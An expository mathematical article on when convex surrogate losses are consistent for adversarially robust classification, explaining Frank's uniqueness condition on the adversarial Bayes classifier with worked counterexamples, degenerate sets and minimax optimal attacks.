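# When convex losses are consistent for adversarially robust classification: the uniqueness condition on the adversarial Bayes classifier

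## Robust error, convex losses and what consistency means

Adversarially robust classification is the study of machine-learning classifiers whose inputs an opponent may alter slightly. Interest in it grew in the early 2010s, when researchers found that changes to an image too small for a person to see can make a neural network mislabel it. The best-known defence is adversarial training, which finds the worst small change to each example and then adjusts the network to do well on the altered data. Robust networks still lag far behind ordinary ones. In *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank (2024) compares a robust method's 71% accuracy under attack on the image collection CIFAR-10 with the over 99% accuracy of an ordinary network that faces no attacker.

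Adversarial training minimises an average loss, usually a convex one, in the hope that this will also minimise the error rate under attack. Whether it does is a mathematical question even for an idealised learner with unlimited data and a free choice of functions. Without an attacker, minimising any of the convex losses in common use also minimises the error rate. Meunier and colleagues (2022) showed in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* that no convex loss guarantees this for every data distribution once there is an attacker. Frank (2024) then proved in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that, for data with a density, the usual convex losses guarantee it exactly when the best robust classifier is, in a suitable sense, unique.

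### Error with and without an attacker

A data point is a vector x with a label, −1 or +1. Two measures describe the data. P0(S) is the probability that a point falls in the region S and has label −1, and P1(S) is the same for label +1. Their sum P = P0 + P1 has total mass 1, and η(x) = dP1/dP is the probability of label +1 at x. A classifier is a (Borel) set A, the set of points that receive label +1; the complement A^C receives −1. Its classification risk is the share of data it mislabels:

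R(A) = P1(A^C) + P0(A).

Learning algorithms produce a real-valued function f rather than a set. Thresholding f at zero gives the classifier A = {f > 0}, and R(f) denotes the risk of A.

Now an adversary, who knows both the classifier and the true label, may move each point by a distance of at most ε in some fixed norm. A point of class +1 counts as an error if any point within ε of it lies in A^C, and a point of class −1 if any point within ε of it lies in A. To write this down, let S_ε(g)(x) be the supremum of a function g over the closed ball of radius ε around x, in other words the worst value of g that the adversary can reach from x. When g is the indicator function of a set, which is 1 on the set and 0 off it, the supremum is 1 as soon as the ball touches the set. The adversarial classification risk is therefore

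R^ε(A) = P1((A^C)^ε) + P0(A^ε),

where A^ε is the set A thickened by ε in every direction.

Two classifiers can agree on all the data and still have different robust errors. Suppose the data consist of a point of class −1 at x = 0 with probability 0.6 and a point of class +1 at x = 1 with probability 0.4. The classifier A = [1/2, ∞) has no ordinary error. At ε = 0.3 the adversary can push the first point up to 0.3 and the second down to 0.7. Neither crosses 1/2, so the robust error is also zero. The classifier A = {1} also labels both points correctly, but any nudge takes the second point out of A, so its robust error is 0.4.

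Once ε reaches 1/2, the ε-balls around both points contain the midpoint x = 1/2. No data lie there, but the adversary can move either point to it, so whichever label the midpoint has, one of the two points can be misclassified. The lowest possible robust error is therefore 0.4, the probability of the less likely point. The empty set, which labels everything −1, achieves this. At ε = 0.6, the earlier threshold at 1/2 has robust error 1, since the adversary can move both points across it.

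### Replacing error by a loss

Nobody trains a network by minimising R or R^ε directly. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, motivate convex losses by recalling that minimising the error rate on a sample is computationally intractable for many classes of functions. Frank (2025), in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, points out that the derivative of the 0-1 error is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent cannot use it to improve the classifier.

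The standard remedy is a surrogate loss φ, a function of the margin, which is f(x) for a point of class +1 and −f(x) for a point of class −1. A large positive margin means a confident correct answer. Throughout, φ is continuous and non-increasing and tends to 0 as the margin grows. Three convex examples cover much of practice: the hinge loss max(1 − α, 0) of support vector machines, the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−α)) of logistic regression, and the exponential loss e^(−α) of the boosting algorithm AdaBoost. The surrogate risk and its adversarial version are

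R_φ(f) = ∫ φ(f) dP1 + ∫ φ(−f) dP0,

R_φ^ε(f) = ∫ S_ε(φ(f)) dP1 + ∫ S_ε(φ(−f)) dP0.

The second formula assigns each data point the largest loss in its ball. On the two-point data with ε = 0.3, the function f(x) = x − 1/2 has margin 1/2 at both points, but the adversary can lower each margin to 0.2. The hinge loss then gives an adversarial surrogate risk of 0.8, compared with 0.5 without the attack. Replacing f by 5f raises the worst margin to 1 and reduces the adversarial surrogate risk to zero.

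### Consistency for one distribution and for all

Training produces a sequence of functions f_1, f_2, … whose surrogate risk, if all goes well, approaches the lowest value that any function can reach. The loss φ is *consistent for a distribution* P0, P1 if every sequence that drives R_φ to its minimum also drives R to its minimum on that distribution. It is *consistent*, without qualification, if this holds for every distribution. The adversarial definitions put R_φ^ε and R^ε in the same places: φ is *adversarially consistent for a distribution* if every sequence that drives R_φ^ε to its minimum there also drives R^ε to its minimum, and *adversarially consistent* if that is so for all distributions. (Much of the older literature calls the ordinary property calibration, a word that papers on adversarial learning use for something else.)

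The definitions use sequences partly because a minimiser may not exist. For example, where every label is +1, the exponential loss keeps falling as f grows and never reaches zero. In ordinary classification, it is enough to let f take the values ±∞ and check the minimisers. Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, point out that this check is not enough under attack, because a minimiser of the adversarial surrogate can be a good classifier while sequences that approach the same minimum are bad ones.

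Ordinary consistency comes down to what happens at a single point. At a point where label +1 has probability η, predicting the value α incurs the conditional risk

C_φ(η, α) = ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α),

and C_φ*(η) denotes its infimum over α. The surrogate risk R_φ(f) is the average of C_φ(η(x), f(x)) over the data. Since f may take any value at any point, the minimum of R_φ is the average of C_φ*(η(x)). For the three losses above the minimisation is elementary:

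| Loss | φ(0) | Best prediction α at η | C_φ*(η) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1 | −1 if η < 1/2, +1 if η > 1/2 | 2 min(η, 1 − η) |
| Logistic | log 2 | log(η/(1 − η)) | −η log η − (1 − η) log(1 − η) |
| Exponential | 1 | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | 2√(η(1 − η)) |

Bartlett and colleagues proved that a convex loss is consistent if and only if it is differentiable at 0 with φ′(0) < 0. All three losses meet this condition. To see why it suffices, suppose η > 1/2, so that +1 is the right label. The slope of C_φ(η, α) at α = 0 is (2η − 1)φ′(0), which is negative, so some positive α gives a value below φ(0). A convex curve never falls below its tangent, so every α ≤ 0 gives a value of at least φ(0). The expected loss at a point where the sign is wrong therefore exceeds its minimum by at least φ(0) − C_φ*(η), which is positive and does not depend on α. If a sequence of functions has expected loss over the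 whole distribution that approaches the minimum, the share of the data where they have the wrong sign must shrink to zero. The case η < 1/2 is symmetric. Frank later gave a criterion that also covers non-convex losses: φ is consistent exactly when C_φ*(η) < φ(0) for every η other than 1/2.

The derivative condition is easy to violate, but a loss that violates it can still be consistent for some distributions. Bartlett and colleagues consider the loss equal to e^(−2α) for α ≤ 0 and e^(−α) for α > 0, which is strictly convex and decreasing but has a kink at zero. A short calculation from their formula shows that for every η between 1/3 and 2/3 the best prediction is exactly 0. If η = 0.6 everywhere, the constant functions f_n = −1/n drive the surrogate risk to its minimum, which is 1, but mislabel 60% of the data when 40% is achievable. The loss is therefore not consistent for all distributions.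 If instead η is 0.9 on half the data and 0.1 on the other half, the best predictions are about ±0.50 and give an expected loss of about 0.82 at each point. A prediction with the wrong sign gives at least 1, so the same loss is consistent for this distribution.

Like that kinked loss, the hinge, logistic and exponential losses fail to be consistent on some distributions under attack. We can't infer from this alone whether they fail on any particular data set. Frank notes that the earlier counterexamples all rested on a single, atypical distribution. They left open the question of which distributions cause the failure, which she answers with her theorem.

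### Where the labels are evenly split

Every convex loss satisfies C_φ*(1/2) = φ(0), and the proof takes two lines:

C_φ*(1/2) ≤ C_φ(1/2, 0) = ½φ(0) + ½φ(0) = φ(0);

C_φ(1/2, α) = ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) ≥ φ(½α − ½α) = φ(0) for every α, by convexity.

So predicting 0 is optimal at a point where the two labels are equally likely. Other predictions may also be optimal (for the hinge loss, everything from −1 to 1 is). For some non-convex losses, predicting 0 is not optimal. The ρ-margin loss equals 1 for negative margins, falls in a straight line to 0 at margin ρ > 0, and stays there. It has φ(0) = 1 but C_φ*(1/2) = 1/2, because a prediction of ±ρ has loss 0 for one label and 1 for the other. Frank and Niles-Weed showed that a loss is adversarially consistent exactly when C_φ*(1/2) < φ(0).

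In ordinary classification the identity does no harm. Either label is wrong half the time at an evenly split point, so the sign of f there doesn't affect R, which is why Frank's criterion leaves out η = 1/2. But the identity causes all the later trouble with convex losses, because zero is also the threshold between the labels. A function that takes the values 1/n and −1/n on an evenly split region can have any pattern of signs there with almost no increase in surrogate risk. Under attack the pattern matters, because the label at each point affects every data point within ε. The adversary can also create evenly split points where the data had none, by moving points of the two classes on top of each other.

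### The best robust classifier

A Bayes classifier is a set that minimises R, and choosing the more probable label at each point gives one. Both {η > 1/2} and {η ≥ 1/2} are Bayes classifiers, because points with η = 1/2 can take either label without changing R. The Bayes classifier is therefore unique, up to sets of probability zero, exactly when the set {η = 1/2} has probability zero.

An *adversarial Bayes classifier* is a set that minimises R^ε. The point-by-point recipe no longer applies. In R, each x lies in exactly one of A and A^C, so it contributes either 1 − η(x) or η(x), and the choice at x affects nothing else. In R^ε, the thickened sets A^ε and (A^C)^ε overlap near the boundary of A, and a data point in the overlap counts as an error whichever class it belongs to. Whether x lies in the overlap depends on the labels throughout the ball around it. In the two-point data set at ε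 = 0.6, splitting the line at the midpoint labels both points correctly but has robust error 1, while labelling everything −1 has robust error 0.4.

The recipe also served as a proof that Bayes classifiers exist. Without it, sets might approach the lowest value of R^ε but never attain it, just as 1/x² approaches zero but never reaches it. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri set out to rule this out in *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (NeurIPS 2021). They start from a sequence of sets A_n whose robust error approaches the minimum. An arbitrary sequence of sets need not have a convergent subsequence, but some subsequence of the thickened sets A_n^ε does converge, apart from a region of zero volume. The set of points that belong to infinitely many of the corresponding A_n then attains the minimum.

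Two theorem statements in the conference paper contained errors. The corrected text, *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (2021), covers every norm but assumes that P0 or P1 has a density. Frank and Niles-Weed removed that assumption, so an adversarial Bayes classifier exists for every data distribution on R^d and every perturbation radius.

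## Two classes that overlap completely within one ball

*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* uses a single data point x to prove that no convex loss is adversarially consistent. The label of x is +1 or −1 with probability 1/2 each, and the functions that cause the failure equal −1/n at x and 1/n everywhere else. Frank and Niles-Weed spread the point over a ball, so that the data have a density, and set ε to twice the ball's radius. Frank later set ε equal to the radius, the smallest value that lets the adversary move every data point to the centre.

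In Frank's version, P0 and P1 are each half of the uniform distribution U on the closed ball of radius ε around the origin. Therefore η = 1/2 at every data point, and a point's position gives no information about its label.

### The best robust error is 1/2

Every classifier A has the same ordinary risk on these data, because R(A) = ½U(A^C) + ½U(A) = 1/2. The adversary can leave a point where it is, so the robust risk is never lower than the ordinary risk, and R^ε(A) ≥ 1/2 for every A. Labelling everything +1 achieves 1/2, because all the class +1 points are classified correctly and all the class −1 points incorrectly, wherever the adversary moves them. Labelling everything −1 also achieves 1/2.

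A classifier that uses both labels at distances less than 2ε from the centre has an adversarial error above 1/2. Suppose it gives the centre label +1. The adversary can move every class −1 point there, so these points contribute 1/2 to the error. If the classifier gives label −1 to another point y less than 2ε from the centre, then the class +1 points within ε of y are also errors, and they make up a positive share of the data. An optimal classifier must therefore give one label to the whole open ball of radius 2ε around the centre.

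### Functions that fail

Now let f_n(0) = −1/n and f_n(x) = 1/n for every other x. The adversary can move any class +1 point to the centre, where f_n is negative. A class −1 point is misclassified without being moved, unless it is at the centre, in which case any move causes an error. So every data point is an error whichever label it has, and R^ε(f_n) = 1, the maximum possible, for every n.

The surrogate risk behaves quite differently. For both classes the worst margin within reach is −1/n, so

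R_φ^ε(f_n) = ½φ(−1/n) + ½φ(−1/n) = φ(−1/n),

which tends to φ(0) because φ is continuous. If φ is convex, no function can have a lower surrogate risk than φ(0):

R_φ^ε(f) ≥ R_φ(f) ≥ C_φ*(1/2) = φ(0).

The first inequality holds because the adversary may leave each point unchanged, the second holds because η = 1/2 throughout, and the final equality is the identity for convex losses proved earlier. The adversarial surrogate risk of f_n therefore converges to its minimum while the robust error stays at 1. With the hinge loss and n = 100, the surrogate risk is 1.01 and its minimum is 1.

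Without the attack, these functions have error 1/2, the best possible, because they label everything +1 except the centre, which has probability zero. Their limit, the function that is zero everywhere, is optimal even under attack, since it labels everything −1 and has robust error 1/2. For the exponential loss, a function attains the minimum of R_φ^ε only if it is zero throughout the open ball of radius 2ε. Every exact minimiser is therefore an optimal robust classifier, and the failure occurs only in minimising sequences.

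The failure also does not depend on how one counts a prediction of exactly zero, since the functions f_n never take that value and have robust error 1 either way. Some earlier papers on adversarial losses counted zero as an error for both labels. Meunier and colleagues point out that this convention makes convex losses inconsistent even without an adversary, because at a single point with evenly split labels, predicting 0 minimises the surrogate risk but has error 1 instead of 1/2. They therefore assign zero a fixed label, as the definition A = {f > 0} also does.

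### Smooth functions fail too

One might blame the isolated value at the centre. A neural network built from continuous operations computes a continuous function, so it can't jump at a single point. But a straight line fails in the same way. (The calculations under this heading are not in the published papers.)

In one dimension, the data fill the interval [−ε, ε]. Let f_n(x) = x/n. The adversary can move x anywhere between x − ε, which is at most 0, and x + ε, which is at least 0. It can therefore make f_n ≤ 0 at every class +1 point and f_n > 0 at every class −1 point except x = −ε, which has probability zero. Again, R^ε(f_n) = 1 for every n.

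The worst margin is (x − ε)/n for class +1 and −(x + ε)/n for class −1. Neither is ever below −2ε/n, so

φ(0) ≤ R_φ^ε(f_n) ≤ φ(−2ε/n),

and the surrogate risk tends to φ(0). For the hinge loss it is exactly 1 + ε/n. The same argument works in any dimension under the Euclidean norm, with f_n(x) = w·x/n for a unit vector w, since w·x lies between −ε and ε on the ball.

Adding an offset changes the size of the failure. Let f_n(x) = (x + b)/n with b between 0 and 2ε. The adversary can still make every class −1 point an error, apart from a set of probability zero, but it can spoil a class +1 point only if x ≤ ε − b. These points make up a share 1 − b/(2ε) of the class, so

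R^ε(f_n) = ½ + ½(1 − b/(2ε)) = 1 − b/(4ε).

The robust error is 1 at b = 0, 3/4 at b = ε, and 1/2, the optimal value, at b = 2ε. The surrogate risk tends to φ(0) in every case. Training with a convex loss could therefore produce a good robust classifier on these data, but a surrogate risk close to its minimum is not evidence that it has done so.

The failure doesn't depend on the ball either. Suppose both classes have the same distribution, which can be any distribution, and let ε be any positive number. Define f_n(x) = sin(πx₁/ε)/n, where x₁ is the first coordinate of x. Moving a point by up to ε in either direction along that coordinate covers a full period of the sine, so the adversary can always reach both signs and R^ε(f_n) = 1. Since f_n stays between −1/n and 1/n, its surrogate risk is at most φ(−1/n) and tends to φ(0). Labelling every point +1 gives a robust error of only 1/2. Every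 convex loss is therefore inconsistent at every positive perturbation radius when the classes are identical.

### Losses that avoid the failure

All these sequences rely on predictions near zero being almost optimal where the labels are evenly split. Such predictions are far from optimal for the ρ-margin loss, φ_ρ(α) = min(1, max(1 − α/ρ, 0)). The function with the isolated value at the centre has R_φ^ε(f_n) = φ_ρ(−1/n) = 1 for every n, whereas the constant function f = ρ achieves 1/2. The surrogate risk of f_n therefore does not approach its minimum, so the high robust error of these functions is not evidence that the loss is inconsistent.

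Frank and Niles-Weed proved more than this for the ρ-margin loss. On every data distribution,

R^ε(f) − min R^ε ≤ R_φ^ε(f) − min R_φ^ε.

The proof uses two facts. First, φ_ρ is at least 1 wherever the 0-1 error is 1, so R_φ^ε(f) ≥ R^ε(f) for every f. Second, the two risks have the same minimum. Frank and Niles-Weed derive this from a duality theorem, but it can also be shown directly, because if A is an adversarial Bayes classifier, the function equal to ρ on A and −ρ on A^C has surrogate risk R^ε(A). Subtracting the common minimum from both sides of the inequality gives the bound, so when the surrogate risk is within 0.01 of its minimum, the robust error is too.

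Frank and Niles-Weed's general theorem, that a loss is adversarially consistent for every distribution exactly when C_φ*(1/2) < φ(0), rules out every convex loss and some non-convex ones. One of these is the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^α), which satisfies φ(α) + φ(−α) = 1 for every α, so at an evenly split point every prediction, including zero, has expected loss 1/2. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* had already ruled it out and proposed shifting it to 1/(1 + e^(α−τ)) with τ > 0. With τ = 1, predicting 0 has loss 0.73, while large predictions of either sign bring the expected loss at an evenly split point down towards 1/2. Meunier and colleagues conjectured that such shifted losses are adversarially consistent, and the general theorem confirmed it.

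The table compares the losses on the data in the ball, using the original f_n with n = 100. The robust error of f_n is 1 in every row, twice the optimum.

| Loss | R_φ^ε(f_n) at n = 100 | Lowest possible R_φ^ε | Adversarially consistent for every distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 1.010 | 1 | No |
| Logistic | 0.698 | 0.693 | No |
| Exponential | 1.010 | 1 | No |
| Sigmoid | 0.5025 | 0.5 | No |
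| Shifted sigmoid, τ = 1 | 0.733 | 0.5 | Yes |
| ρ-margin | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |

One direction of the theorem is the counterexample itself, which used nothing about φ except continuity and C_φ*(1/2) = φ(0). For the other direction, suppose that C_φ*(1/2) < φ(0). As a function of η, C_φ* is an infimum of straight lines, so it is concave. It is also symmetric about 1/2, and so takes its largest value there. Now consider a prediction α between −c and c. Because φ is non-increasing, its expected loss satisfies

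C_φ(η, α) = ηφ(α) + (1 − η)φ(−α) ≥ φ(c).

If c is small enough, φ(c) exceeds C_φ*(1/2) by continuity, and therefore C_φ*(η) for every η. The expected loss of a prediction near zero is then at least φ(c) − C_φ*(1/2) above the minimum, whatever the label probability.

The remaining step is to extend this fact to data under attack. Frank and Niles-Weed show that any sequence that minimises R_φ^ε must also minimise the ordinary surrogate risk on the data as the strongest adversary would rearrange them. On the rearranged data, the share of points where f_n lies between −c and c must therefore shrink to zero. The 0-1 error jumps when a prediction crosses zero, and two predictions near zero can have opposite signs but almost equal surrogate losses. Once the predictions stay at least c away from zero, a change of sign changes the surrogate loss by an amount that doesn't vanish as n grows, so a sequence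 that minimises the surrogate risk must also minimise the robust error.

### What one distribution can't settle

In the conclusion of *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification*, Meunier and colleagues warn that adversarial training with inconsistent losses can leave the robust error far above the best achievable. The paper has no experiments, and its counterexample gives little reason to expect such a gap in practice. The two classes in the counterexample are identical, so no classifier can beat a coin toss on them even without an attacker, and nobody would train an image classifier on such data.

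The same paper also proves that if some classifier has zero robust error on a distribution, every loss that is consistent in the ordinary sense, convex or not, is adversarially consistent there. The two-point data set at ε = 0.3 is an example of such a distribution. The result is easy to prove for the losses considered here. A function that takes a large positive value on that classifier's set and a large negative value off it has an adversarial surrogate risk close to zero, so the minimum is zero. Every point that the adversary can turn into an error has a worst loss of at least φ(0), so R^ε(f) ≤ R_φ^ε(f)/φ(0). The robust error therefore tends to zero whenever the surrogate risk does.

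The counterexample matters even though its data are useless for classification, because the same failure can occur when such data are only a small part of a data set. Suppose that 2% of the data lies in a ball where the two classes are identically distributed, and that the other 98% lies far away and some classifier labels it without any robust error. The best robust error is then 1%. A sequence of functions can label the 98% without robust error, approach the minimum surrogate risk there, and behave like f_n on the ball. Its total surrogate risk then tends to the minimum while its robust error stays at 2%. The share of data in the evenly split region limits the size of this failure.

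Most realistic data fall between identical classes and classes that can be separated without robust error. In such data, some points of opposite classes are so close together that no classifier has zero robust error, but no region of positive probability has evenly split labels. Neither the counterexample nor the 2023 theorem determines when a convex loss fails on these data.

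## When different optimal classifiers count as one

By Frank's consistency theorem, whether the usual convex losses are consistent for data with a density depends on whether the best robust classifier is unique. Uniqueness here has to ignore harmless differences between classifiers, so requiring that only one set attain the lowest robust error would be too strict. For example, a classifier that labels everything above a threshold +1 can give the threshold itself either label, and points that no attack can reach can have any label. The usual notion of uniqueness doesn't work for this purpose.

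### Why equality almost everywhere fails

In ordinary classification, two classifiers count as the same if they differ only on a set of probability zero. Under attack, such classifiers can have very different errors, as when only the centre of the ball received the other label. The same can happen with any data that have a density on the real line. For example, the classifier ℝ labels every point +1, while the set of irrational numbers, used as a classifier, labels the irrationals +1 and the rationals −1. The two differ only on the rationals, which have total length zero, so their ordinary risks are equal. But every interval contains both rational and irrational numbers, so when the classifier is the set of irrationals, the adversary can move any data point to a point with the wrong label. That classifier therefore has robust error 1, while ℝ misclassifies only class −1.

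Under almost-everywhere equality, classifiers that should count as one can also count as different. Two optimal classifiers may disagree on a region that contains a lot of data, even though every way of labelling that region is optimal.

In *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, Frank therefore looks at the sets that lie between two classifiers. Adversarial Bayes classifiers A₁ and A₂ are *equivalent up to degeneracy* if every Borel set E with

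A₁ ∩ A₂ ⊂ E ⊂ A₁ ∪ A₂

attains the lowest robust error too. Frank calls the adversarial Bayes classifier *unique up to degeneracy* when every pair of optimal sets is equivalent in this sense. A set D is *degenerate* for an adversarial Bayes classifier A if one can relabel the points of D in any pattern and still have an adversarial Bayes classifier. In symbols, every Borel set E with A − D ⊂ E ⊂ A ∪ D must be optimal. So A₁ and A₂ are equivalent exactly when the region where they disagree, A₁ △ A₂, is degenerate for either of them.

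The two extreme sets, A₁ ∩ A₂ and A₁ ∪ A₂, are always optimal. A point within ε of the intersection is within ε of both sets, and a point within ε of the union is within ε of at least one, so

P0((A₁ ∪ A₂)^ε) + P0((A₁ ∩ A₂)^ε) ≤ P0(A₁^ε) + P0(A₂^ε).

The complements satisfy the same inequality under P1. Adding the two inequalities shows that the robust errors of the union and the intersection sum to at most twice the minimum, so each must equal the minimum. Only sets strictly between the intersection and the union can therefore fail to be optimal. On the ball, the empty set and the whole space are both optimal, but the whole space without its centre lies between them and has robust error 1. The adversarial Bayes classifier is therefore not unique up to degeneracy on those data.

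The definition is useful only for ε > 0. Without an attacker, the labels of evenly split points don't affect R, so any two Bayes classifiers are equivalent.

### An example with a degenerate set

Frank illustrates the definition with data on the interval [−1, 1], where class −1 occupies the middle and class +1 the two sides:

p0(x) = 1/5 for |x| ≤ 1/4, and p1(x) = 3/5 for 1/4 < |x| ≤ 1.

Both densities are zero elsewhere. Class −1 has total mass 1/10 and class +1 has 9/10. Since the classes do not overlap, a classifier that assigns label −1 exactly when |x| ≤ 1/4 has no ordinary error.

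This classifier does poorly under attack. At each of the two borders it misclassifies a strip of width ε from each class, so for ε ≤ 1/4 its robust error is 2ε(1/5 + 3/5) = 8ε/5. Class +1 is three times as dense as class −1, so moving the borders inwards lowers the error. Suppose the classifier gives label −1 only to |x| ≤ 1/4 − ε. The adversary can't move any class +1 point that far, so the only errors are the class −1 points with |x| > 1/4 − 2ε. For ε ≤ 1/8 these occupy a total length of 4ε, and the robust error is 4ε/5. The other serious candidate is ℝ, which labels everything +1 and has robust error 1/10 at every radius. The two errors are equal at ε = 1/8. By comparing the possible sets, Frank shows that the classifier with the narrower middle is optimal up to ε = 1/8 and that ℝ is optimal from there on.

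For ε between 1/8 and 1/4, many other classifiers are as good as ℝ. For any Borel subset S of [−1/4 + ε, 1/4 − ε], the classifier that labels S −1 and everything else +1 is optimal. Class +1 points lie outside [−1/4, 1/4], so the adversary can't move them into S, and the classifier makes no errors on them. All its errors come from class −1, which has total mass 1/10, so its robust error is at most 1/10, which is the minimum. Since S can be any Borel subset of [−1/4 + ε, 1/4 − ε], such as the whole interval, a single point or all its rationals, that interval is a degenerate set.

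The table gives the errors at one radius on each side of the switch.

| Points with label −1 | Robust error, ε = 1/16 | Ordinary error, ε = 1/16 | Robust error, ε = 3/16 | Ordinary error, ε = 3/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| ≤ 1/4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| \|x\| ≤ 1/4 − ε | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.10 | 0.075 |
| Rationals with \|x\| ≤ 1/4 − ε | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

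At ε = 3/16, the last three classifiers are all optimal and count as one. At ε = 1/8, where the optimal classifier switches, the classifier with the shrunken middle and ℝ are both optimal, but they are also equivalent. The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy at every radius.

Equivalent classifiers can still differ in ordinary error, the error on unattacked data. For ε between 1/8 and 1/4, ℝ mislabels all of class −1, which has total mass 1/10, while the classifier with the shrunken middle mislabels a mass of 2ε/5. The gap is (1 − 4ε)/10, or 1/20 at ε = 1/8. Frank's paper gives the gap as (2/5)(1 − 4ε), which can't be right because at ε = 1/8 it equals 1/5, more than the total mass of class −1.

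### How large a degenerate set can be

The switch comes at ε = 1/8 because the middle interval, whose length is 1/2 − 2ε, is then exactly 2ε long. If an optimal classifier on the line gives label −1 to an interval shorter than 2ε and label +1 on both sides of it, every class −1 point inside the interval is already an error, because the adversary can move it out. Relabeling all or part of the interval as +1 therefore adds no class −1 errors and may remove some class +1 errors, so the interval is degenerate. Frank proves that this also holds for intervals of length exactly 2ε and for short intervals of label +1.

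A degenerate interval within the support of the data can't be longer than 2ε. If it were, it would contain data points whose whole ε-ball lay inside it. When the whole interval has a single label, those points are errors only if they belong to the other class. When the rationals in the interval get one label and the irrationals get the other, those points are errors whichever class they belong to, so the two labellings can't both be optimal.

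Degenerate sets are often even more limited. Frank shows that if the data fill an interval and both labels have positive probability throughout it, a degenerate set can contain only boundary points of the classifier and points at least ε away from the data. On such data, for example, the classifiers ∅ and ℝ are never equivalent. The example above allows a larger degenerate set because each data point in that example has only one possible label.

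### How much error the adversary can force

Proving that a classifier is optimal requires showing that no other classifier has lower adversarial error, and there are too many classifiers to check individually. An easier approach is to find how much error the adversary can force on all classifiers at once.

Suppose that the adversary acts before the learner chooses a classifier. The adversary moves each point by at most ε, which turns P0 and P1 into new distributions P0′ and P1′. Two points that start in the same place may move in different directions. The *Wasserstein-∞ distance* between two distributions of equal mass is the smallest r such that one can rearrange the first into the second without moving any mass further than r. The adversary may therefore choose any P0′ within distance ε of P0, and any P1′ within distance ε of P1.

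The learner faces no further attack, so the best classifier takes the more probable label at each point. If η′ is the probability of label +1 on the moved data, the unavoidable error is

R̄(P0′, P1′) = ∫ min(η′, 1 − η′) d(P0′ + P1′).

When the moved distributions have densities, this is the area under the lower of the two curves. For every classifier A and every permitted attack,

R^ε(A) ≥ P1′(A^C) + P0′(A) ≥ R̄(P0′, P1′).

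The first inequality holds because a class −1 point that ends up in A must have started within ε of A, and similarly for class +1 and A^C. The second holds because the error of A can't be lower than the error from choosing the best label at every point. So any attack gives a lower bound on the robust error of every classifier.

The minimax theorem asserts that the best such bound is exact:

min R^ε(A) = max R̄(P0′, P1′),

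where the minimum runs over all classifiers and the maximum over both Wasserstein-∞ balls. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, describe it as a zero-sum game between the learner and the adversary in which both have an optimal strategy that involves no randomness. Their theorem on ℝ^d assumes that the data have a density, an assumption that Frank and Niles-Weed later removed. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, had already proved the corresponding theorem for surrogate losses, in which C_φ*(η′) replaces min(η′, 1 − η′).

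A pair (P0*, P1*) that attains the maximum is an *optimal attack*. Let P* = P0* + P1*, and let η* = dP1*/dP* be the probability of label +1 at a point after the attack. The *tied region* is the set where η* = 1/2.

The following construction gives an optimal attack for Frank's example, though this calculation is not in the published papers. Let δ be the smaller of ε and 1/8. On the right-hand side, the adversary moves the class −1 points between 1/4 − 2δ and 1/4 to the right by δ, and the class +1 points between 1/4 and 1/4 + 2δ to the left by δ. Both groups now fill the interval from 1/4 − δ to 1/4 + δ, with densities 1/5 and 3/5. The adversary does the mirror image on the left and leaves all other points where they are. In the two overlaps η* is 3/4, and elsewhere it is 0 or 1. The best label in the overlaps is +1, which misclassifies a mass of 2 · 2δ · 1/5 = 4δ/5. This equals 4ε/5 for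 ε up to 1/8 and 1/10 for larger ε. In each case, some classifier has exactly this robust error, so both the attack and the classifier are optimal.

When ε ≥ 1/8, the attack leaves no data between −1/8 and 1/8. The interval one can relabel freely, [−1/4 + ε, 1/4 − ε], lies inside this gap.

### What an optimal attack reveals about every optimal classifier

If A is an adversarial Bayes classifier and (P0*, P1*) is an optimal attack, the two ends of the chain of inequalities are equal, so both inequalities must be equalities. This gives two conditions, which Frank calls complementary slackness:

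P0(A^ε) = P0*(A) and P1((A^C)^ε) = P1*(A^C);

A contains almost every point with η* > 1/2 and almost no point with η* < 1/2, as measured by P*.

According to the equations, whenever the adversary can make A misclassify a point, the optimal attack does so, except on a set of probability zero. The condition on η* makes A optimal as an ordinary classifier for the moved data. The attack doesn't depend on A, so these conditions hold for every adversarial Bayes classifier with the same optimal attack. Two adversarial Bayes classifiers can therefore disagree on the moved data only in the tied region.

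The condition on η* is not sufficient by itself. In the example, removing one point y with 1/2 < y < 1 from an optimal classifier doesn't change its error on the moved data, but the class +1 points within ε of y become errors.

### Three equivalent tests for uniqueness

For data with a density and ε > 0, Frank proves that the following statements are equivalent:

- The adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy.
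- P0(A^ε), the robust error that comes from class −1, has the same value for every adversarial Bayes classifier A. One may use P1((A^C)^ε) instead, since the two always add up to the minimum.
- There is an optimal attack whose tied region has mass zero, P*(η* = 1/2) = 0.

Applying the definition directly requires knowing every adversarial Bayes classifier and checking all the sets between each pair. Proving uniqueness by comparing values of P0(A^ε) also requires knowing every adversarial Bayes classifier, but two with different values are enough to disprove it. For the identical classes on the ball, P0(A^ε) is 0 for the empty set and 1/2 for the whole space, so uniqueness fails.

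The test with the tied region is usually the most useful for proving uniqueness, since it needs only one attack. Under the attack constructed above, η* is never 1/2, so the adversarial Bayes classifier in Frank's example is unique up to degeneracy at every radius. This argument doesn't require listing candidate classifiers. The surrogate risk also depends on η*, and the proof of the consistency theorem uses the uniqueness condition through this dependence.

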